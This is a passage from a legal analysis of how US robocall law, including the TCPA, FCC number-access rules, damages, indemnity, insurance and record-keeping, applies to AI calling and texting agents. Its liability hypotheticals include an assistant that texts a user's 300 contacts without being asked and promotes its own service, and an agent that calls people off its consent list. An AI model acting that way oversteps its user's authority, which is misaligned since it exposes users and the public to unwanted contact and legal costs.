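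The attorneys general also said that some callers get past simple checks by buying a "shelf" company, which somebody registered years ago and left inactive, to make a new business look established. They suggested looking for other evidence of a real business, such as a website, social media accounts, advertisements or attendance at trade shows. Some of that evidence is getting weaker because an AI system can produce a website and months of social media posts for very little money. A bank account in the customer's name or a refundable deposit would be harder to fake.

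The FCC does not appear to have adopted the April or July proposals by early December 2026. It has moved faster on access to phone numbers. In December 2025 it extended the requirement to certify compliance with the robocall rules from new applicants to all internet phone companies that get numbers directly, according to an FCC announcement. In November 2026 it added national security certifications and a stricter authorization process for these companies, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. It also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

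Those rules apply to companies at the top of the supply chain, but a robocaller may get its numbers from a reseller several steps below. In March 2026 the FCC opened a separate proposal on how providers use, report and resell numbers. That proposal matters more for AI agents because a deployer will usually get its number through a calling platform.

### What a similar duty would require of companies that give agents numbers

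The FCC may already have authority over some of these companies. In its July proposal, it took the view that dialing platforms, cloud service providers, call centers and number suppliers count as voice service providers if they provide voice communications to an end user, directly or indirectly, using North American phone numbers. The FCC presented this as a clarification of existing law and asked for comment. If it is right, a company that sells ready-made calling agents may need its own entry in the database, and other providers would have to refuse its calls until it had one.

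It can be hard to decide who the end user is. If the roofing company runs its own agent through a calling platform, the roofer is the end user and the platform supplies the service. If a software company runs agents for ten roofers, it could claim to be an end user that merely buys phone service. The FCC asked whether to clarify this. A software company that gives each roofer a phone number and places calls in that roofer's name looks more like a supplier, and an exemption would let it hide ten callers behind one account. It would also be awkward for a platform to defend TCPA lawsuits by calling itself a mere conduit and then deny that it provides a voice service.

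Under a duty modeled on the phone network's rules, the company supplying a phone number would have to identify and verify the deployer before the agent gets the number. A software company acting for others would have to do the same for each client. The named customer would have to be a person or business, not the agent, so that a traceback could not end at software.

The supplier would also have to control which number the agent displays. It could assign the number itself or test whether the deployer controls an existing one, for example by calling it and asking for a code. The agent should not be able to change the number by putting a different one in its request to the platform. Life Corporation could not have displayed Sullivan's number if its phone service had worked this way.

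The originating provider may know only the calling platform, so the platform needs records that match a number and a time to a particular deployer within the 24 hours allowed for a traceback. It should also log which user started the task and whether the user or the agent supplied the number, because courts consider both when deciding who made a call. A deployer that runs several agents on one number would need separate logs for each agent to tell which one had called the woman.

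The supplier would then watch how its customers use their numbers and could shut off one number without disconnecting its other customers. The warning signs that phone companies already use, such as a burst of calls from one number or many unanswered calls, apply to agents too. They are less useful for catching an agent that makes forty careful calls a day, each to a different homeowner who never consented. The platform could find those calls only by checking the deployer's consent records or monitoring complaints.

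This would be a heavy burden for ordinary people. Someone whose assistant phones three restaurants to find a table should not have to send a passport scan to another technology company, which might lose it in a data breach. The FCC's April proposal suggests a way to reduce the burden, since it would require more of high-volume callers. A supplier could give individuals a number with a low daily limit after a simple identity check, and require the full set of documents only from customers who want to make more calls. The supplier would have to count calls per person rather than per account, or a deployer could get around the limit by opening a hundred small accounts.

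Most model providers would fall outside such a duty, as ElevenLabs did, because they don't give anyone access to the phone network. A provider that included a phone number with its agent would be covered. A duty limited to voice calls would also leave out agents that text, since the database doesn't cover texts and the FCC has not required carriers to vet the businesses that send them. If the FCC tightened the rules only for calls, a deployer that lost its calling account could have the same agent text the same people.

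## Calculate the exposure and see who bears it

Suppose the woman traces the call about her roof to the roofing company, and a court finds that she never agreed to it. She will usually recover $500, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law willfully or knowingly. The Act doesn't make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so few people would hire a lawyer over a single call.

The Eastern District of Wisconsin explained in *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026) that a class action changes the lawyer's incentive, because the lawyer typically takes a third of the total. The court cited a settlement in which Capital One agreed to pay about $75.5 million, including $15.7 million for the class's lawyers. The judge in that case observed that the threat of bankruptcy can force a company to settle before anyone has decided whether it broke the law.

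### How many violations one call contains

Section 227(b) sets damages per violation, and one contact can involve more than one violation. John Lary, a doctor, received a fax advertisement on his emergency line. In *John Lary v. Trinity Physician Financial & Insurance Services* (Pryor, 2015), the Eleventh Circuit held that the sender had broken both the ban on autodialing emergency lines and the ban on junk faxes, and so owed $1,000 for one fax.

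A federal court in Texas allowed only one award per call or text under the do-not-call provision, § 227(c), so a plaintiff who had received thirteen got $6,500, according to Manatt's *One Call, One Damage Award, Holds Texas Federal Court*. That provision sets damages at "up to" $500, so a judge may award less. But the Sixth Circuit lets a recipient recover under both § 227(b) and § 227(c) for the same call, so an AI-voice sales call to a mobile number on the do-not-call registry could cost $1,000, or $3,000 with triple damages, if the person has received more than one. In Texas, section 305.053 of the Business and Commerce Code adds a state claim against whoever "originates" the communication, for $500 per violation of § 227.

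### *Wakefield v. ViSalus* and the limits on a huge award

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of customers and promoters. When people lost interest, it called them to win them back, and by 2015 its software could make tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield left the network in 2013 but received five recorded messages in April 2015. She sued on behalf of everyone ViSalus had called with recorded messages without a current record of their written consent. In 2019 a jury found that the company had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, which at $500 each came to $925,220,000.

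ViSalus had a possible consent defense that it never used at trial. Its customers had given it their numbers, and the FCC had already excused nine other companies from the written-consent rule for past calls. ViSalus asked the FCC for the same waiver but didn't raise consent in its answer to the lawsuit, and later withdrew a request to add it. The FCC granted the waiver about two months after the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit held that the waiver came too late.

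The company also argued that the total violated due process. In a 1919 case about railway fares, the Supreme Court said that a statutory penalty violates due process if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". In *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* (Tallman, 2022), the Ninth Circuit held that this test applies to the total as well as to each $500 award. It reasoned that multiplying a fixed sum by millions of calls can produce a total far larger than is needed to compensate people or deter violations.

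Tallman sent the case back and told the trial judge to consider seven factors, including the amount per person, the total, how persistent and blameworthy the conduct was, and awards in similar cases. But he expected courts to reduce an award "only very rarely". Congress had set a minimum of $500 and no maximum, although it knew how to limit class awards. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, for example, caps them at $500,000 or one percent of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less.

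The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In February 2024 the trial judge avoided the constitutional question by ordering that class members be invited to claim their money. He thought that if no more than 15 percent did, the payout would be unlikely to raise a constitutional problem, and some or all of the unclaimed money could go back to ViSalus. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, points out that the judge didn't explain why 15 percent, or about $139 million, would be acceptable. The case doesn't appear to have produced a final figure since.

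Other courts are little more predictable for companies. In *Golan v. FreeEats.com*, the Eighth Circuit approved a cut from $1.6 billion to about $32 million, as RumbergerKirk's *Unwanted Text Messages Causing a State-Federal Litigation Divide* reports. That is roughly $10 a call. Some appeals courts have suggested that only the amount per violation matters, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit set aside a judge's reduction of a $91 million award under a New York consumer law and required him to apply the seven factors, as Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter* (2024) reports. A deployer therefore can't rely on due process to reduce an award, especially one of a few million dollars.

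### Whose knowledge triples the award

In Lary's case, Pryor held that a defendant acts willfully or knowingly only if it knows the facts that make the contact unlawful, such as that the number is an emergency line. He reasoned that if knowing one was making a call were enough, almost every violation would qualify. Lary's own evidence was that the company had used a third party to send its faxes, which suggested it might not have known about his.

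Other decisions follow a similar approach. A court quoted by Severson required more than recklessness. The Ninth Circuit refused triple damages against McKesson in 2023 because an earlier FCC warning hadn't explained which of McKesson's faxes were unlawful, according to Manatt's *Treble Damages Require Willful, Knowing Conduct, Ninth Circuit Says*. In a case described in Greenspoon Marder's *TCPA Defense Update Fake Consent Numbers Defeat Willfulness Claims*, a man had given a company somebody else's number. The number's owner couldn't get triple damages because the company had no reason to know the number wasn't the man's.

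A company loses this protection once somebody tells it to stop. In *Glasser* (2020), a loan servicer admitted that a customer had told its representative not to call her, but it kept calling her with recorded messages. The Eleventh Circuit considered this a knowing violation, as the National Law Review's *Glasser Half-Full* explains.

If the woman tells an AI agent to stop, however, perhaps nobody at the roofing company will hear about it. The company could argue that software can't know anything in the legal sense and that nobody on its staff knew of the request. This argument should fail if the company assigned the agent to receive such requests and kept the transcript. A business that tells customers to write to a mailbox can't fairly claim ignorance if it never opens the mail. But no appellate court appears to have decided the point, and a judge who required actual knowledge might limit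 the award to $500.

It also matters why the agent made the call. If the manager told it to find strangers and phone them, he knew that it would use an artificial voice and that nobody had consented. He didn't need to know the woman's name. If he told it to call only people on a consent list and it called her neighbor, the company probably didn't know, so it would owe $500 for that call. It would be harder for the company to argue that it didn't know about calls made after the neighbor complained.

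Hiring a software company to run the agent doesn't necessarily protect the roofer. Under the trial judge's reasoning in *Krakauer*, the roofer could owe triple damages because of what the software company's staff knew.

### Why private suits cost more than fines

The Congressional Research Service reports that the government collected none of the robocall penalties it imposed in 2023 but did better in court in 2024, when the Justice Department obtained a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man for thousands of spoofed robocalls. A company that had facilitated billions of robocalls received a $10 million penalty that year, but payment was suspended because the company couldn't pay.

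The Supreme Court has since made it clearer that a company can wait before paying an FCC fine. On June 4, 2026, in a case phone companies brought over customers' location data, it held 8–1 that the FCC may issue fines without a jury because its orders aren't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Justice Department must win a new trial before a company has to pay, and the FCC's findings carry no weight at that trial. The department has five years to sue. In the meantime, no interest builds up, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. More companies may now refuse to pay, although a trial is expensive and can damage their reputations.

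Steve Kramer, who commissioned the fake Biden calls, doesn't have to pay his $6 million fine unless the Justice Department takes him to court and wins.

Two bills in Congress would require phone companies to post bonds of up to $100,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, a forfeited bond could pay consumers' damages. But at $500 per violation, $100,000 would cover only 200 violations, a tiny fraction of the calls in a case like *ViSalus*.

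### Three cases with numbers

The amounts below are federal damages under § 227 and exclude legal costs and state claims. When several parties could be liable for the same violation, the recipient would probably collect only once, so the rows shouldn't be added together.

| Party | Assistant phones 12 plumbers | Agent makes 10,000 AI-voice sales calls | Assistant texts 300 contacts unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
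| User | Probably $0; $2,500 if she chose plumbers who hadn't consented | Usually $0 for an employee; up to $5 million if personally responsible for the calls | $0 |
| Deployer | Probably $0; $2,500 if its assistant chose plumbers who hadn't consented | $5 million, or $15 million if knowing | $0 for one personal text each; up to $180,000 in the sales example below |
| Calling platform | Probably $0 | $0 if it only carried the calls; up to $5 million if it helped choose recipients | Probably $0 |
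| Model provider | $0 | Probably $0 | $0 |
| Fact that would change the answer | Why the plumbers published their numbers | What was wrong with the consent | Whether the assistant sold something or used an AI voice |

A homeowner with a leaking pipe asks her AI assistant to phone twelve plumbers for quotes. It calls each one once, in an artificial voice, using the numbers on their websites. Seven of the numbers are ordinary business landlines, which the voice rule doesn't cover. The other five are mobiles, so the most she or the assistant's company could owe is 5 × $500 = $2,500, or $7,500 if a judge tripled it. The likely figure is zero, because the plumbers probably consented by publishing their numbers for customers.

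That defense does not apply if the assistant finds a plumber's private number in an old social media post, and it is weaker if his website asks people not to use automated callers. Whether the homeowner or the assistant's company would then owe the money depends on which of them chose the plumbers.

One user's risk is small, but the company that runs the assistant could make the same mistake for every user. If 100,000 users each had five such calls made to people who hadn't consented, damages at $500 per call would total $250 million. Damages under state law can also exceed those under the TCPA. If all twelve plumbers were in California and the company secretly recorded confidential calls with them, they could seek $5,000 each, or $60,000 in total.

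The roofing company buys 10,000 mobile numbers from a lead generator and has its own agent make one sales call to each. Assume the voice speaks on every call and the same web form failed to make clear that people were agreeing to the roofer's calls. At $500 per call, the damages are $5 million. If the manager knew about the defect, a judge could award up to $15 million.

A class action is easier when everyone's consent has the same defect. Greenberg Traurig describes a New York case, *Aley v. Lightfire Partners*, in which a judge certified a class against a company that had bought numbers through a third party and relied on consents from someone else's website. If each person's consent instead depended on a different conversation, the roofer could argue that the court would need thousands of separate inquiries.

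The total could fall to zero, depending on what was wrong with the consent. If people plainly agreed to artificial-voice calls but the form lacked wording that the FCC requires, a court in the Fifth Circuit might reject the claims under *Bradford*. The Wisconsin judge in *Van Elzen* also refused to read a written-agreement requirement into the Act. These decisions don't help the roofer if people never agreed to hear from it.

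Suppose the agent calls 2,000 of these people again, and all their numbers are on the do-not-call registry. The second round adds $1 million under § 227(b). If the court counts both calls to each person under § 227(c), the 4,000 calls could add up to $2 million more, bringing the total to $8 million. The roofer could contest that last $2 million. In September 2026 a federal judge in Florida held that mobile users aren't "residential telephone subscribers" who can sue under the do-not-call provisions (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026, *Florida Federal Court Holds That The TCPA's Do-Not-Call Provisions Do Not Apply*).

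The manager acted for the company, so the company would normally pay, although some courts hold executives personally liable for unlawful calls they directed. The calling platform would share the $5 million exposure only if it did more than dial the roofer's list. The model provider probably owes nothing under the TCPA.

Suppose a user lets her assistant read her address book so that it can arrange a dinner. Without asking her, it sends one ordinary text about the dinner to each of the 300 people in the book. The assistant used no voice and generated no numbers, so § 227(b) doesn't apply, and a dinner invitation isn't a sales call under § 227(c). The federal damages are therefore zero.

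The result changes if the assistant also invites people to subscribe to the service that runs it, then texts them a reminder. Suppose 180 of the contacts are on the do-not-call registry and have no relationship with that company. They would have received 360 sales texts, for which damages could reach $180,000. The company would probably have to pay, because the user didn't choose to send the texts. It would owe nothing under the do-not-call provision in a court that follows the Seventh Circuit's view that texts aren't telephone calls.

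If the assistant had instead phoned all 300 people's mobiles in an artificial voice, the damages could have been 300 × $500 = $150,000, even if it wasn't selling anything. Some contacts may have consented to calls from the user by giving her their numbers, but the company would struggle to show that they had consented to calls its software made without her request. If she ran the agent on her own computer, there might be no company to share the liability, and she could owe the full $150,000.

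### Indemnity, insurance and contribution

A court decides who must pay the recipients, but contracts and insurance can then shift that loss to another company. Under an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. A roofer would want its AI calling service to cover losses from calls the AI agent chose to make on its own, while calling platforms usually want the customer to cover losses from the customer's campaigns. If a vendor has promised to obey the TCPA but not to pay for violations, the roofer may have to sue for breach of contract.

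The contract's cap on liability can matter more than the indemnity. Suppose the roofer pays a software company $2,000 a month, and the contract limits either side's liability to one year's fees. If the cap covers the indemnity, the roofer could recover only $24,000 of its $5 million loss. An uncapped indemnity from a company with no assets would be worth even less. Some states also refuse to enforce indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing, so a company that owes triple damages might be unable to pass them on.

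A consumer assistant's terms might also require the user to cover the company's losses. That could be reasonable if the user told the assistant to call a list of strangers. It would be much harder to defend if the assistant called her 300 contacts without asking, and a judge might find the clause too unfair to enforce.

Contribution is a claim that another wrongdoer should pay its share even though no contract requires it. The TCPA has no provision for contribution. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to create such a right for companies that had broken federal antitrust law, because Congress hadn't provided one. Under the same reasoning, a roofer that pays the whole $5 million probably can't use the TCPA to make its calling platform pay half. The loss may therefore fall on whichever company the plaintiffs choose to sue, unless the companies agreed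 in their contract who would bear it.

Insurance often doesn't cover this liability. In *Valley Forge Insurance v. Swiderski Electronics* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an ordinary business liability policy could cover a junk-fax suit, because the policy covered invasions of privacy. Insurers had by then begun adding exclusions for suits under the TCPA, and these are now common in business liability policies. A policy without one may still exclude privacy claims. The Ninth Circuit relied on such an exclusion in *Los Angeles Lakers v. Federal Insurance* (2017) to deny the basketball team coverage for a suit over an automated text to a fan.

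Even if a policy covers the basic award, it may not cover triple damages. The Act requires intent only for triple damages, as the Eleventh Circuit noted in *Alea London Limited v. America Home Services Inc*, a dispute between an insurer and its customer. An exclusion for deliberate violations could therefore leave the roofer insured for an honest mistake but not for ignoring opt-outs. The roofer should check its policy for exclusions related to calls, privacy and AI before the agent starts dialing.

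### The records that decide the case

*Van Elzen* is a useful guide to what a company needs to prove. David Van Elzen received four texts in August 2024 from American Home Shield, which sells home warranties, although his number had been on the do-not-call registry since 2011. The company produced a call log and a web form with his name and number and the consent wording above the button. It had phoned the number and reached a voicemail greeting that gave his name. A forensic analyst had found evidence of deleted browsing records and visits to similar websites on his laptop.

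Van Elzen denied filling in the form, and the judge left the question of consent for a jury because the evidence was strong but not as conclusive as a video. The company still won, because the judge held that its precautions protected it even if it had been wrong about his consent. It had written do-not-call procedures, trained its staff, used software to block people who had opted out, and subscribed to the national registry.

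The defense that saved the company applies only to do-not-call claims. If it had called Van Elzen's mobile in an AI voice, it would have needed to win on consent, because § 227(b) has no equivalent defense for reasonable procedures. A deployer should therefore be able to produce these records for every campaign:

- **Consent and opt-outs:** the exact page or recording in which the person agreed, what she entered, the time, and every later request to stop. In *ViSalus*, the company's missing consent records determined who belonged to the class.
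- **Instructions to the agent:** the user's prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, the tools available to the agent and any list that a person approved. These help establish who made the call and whether anyone knew it was unlawful.
- **Source of each number:** the form, customer file, web page or broker it came from, and the results of the registry and reassigned-number checks.
- **Call and message logs:** the number, time, displayed caller ID, channel and outcome, with a recording or transcript where the law allows. The log should also show whether the AI voice actually spoke. In *Ybarra v. Dish Network* (2015), the Fifth Circuit held that a call doesn't violate the prerecorded-voice rule if no recording plays.
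- **Contracts and complaints:** who agreed to check consent, who promised to cover losses, which complaints reached each company, and what it did about them.

People generally have four years to sue under the TCPA, and the Telemarketing Sales Rule requires businesses to keep many of these records for five. A calling platform that deletes transcripts after thirty days could leave the roofer without evidence long before the woman sues. The roofer should get its own copies and must stop deleting them once it expects a lawsuit. Some of those transcripts may prove her case, but without them the roofer may be unable to show that she agreed to the call or that its agent stopped when she asked.
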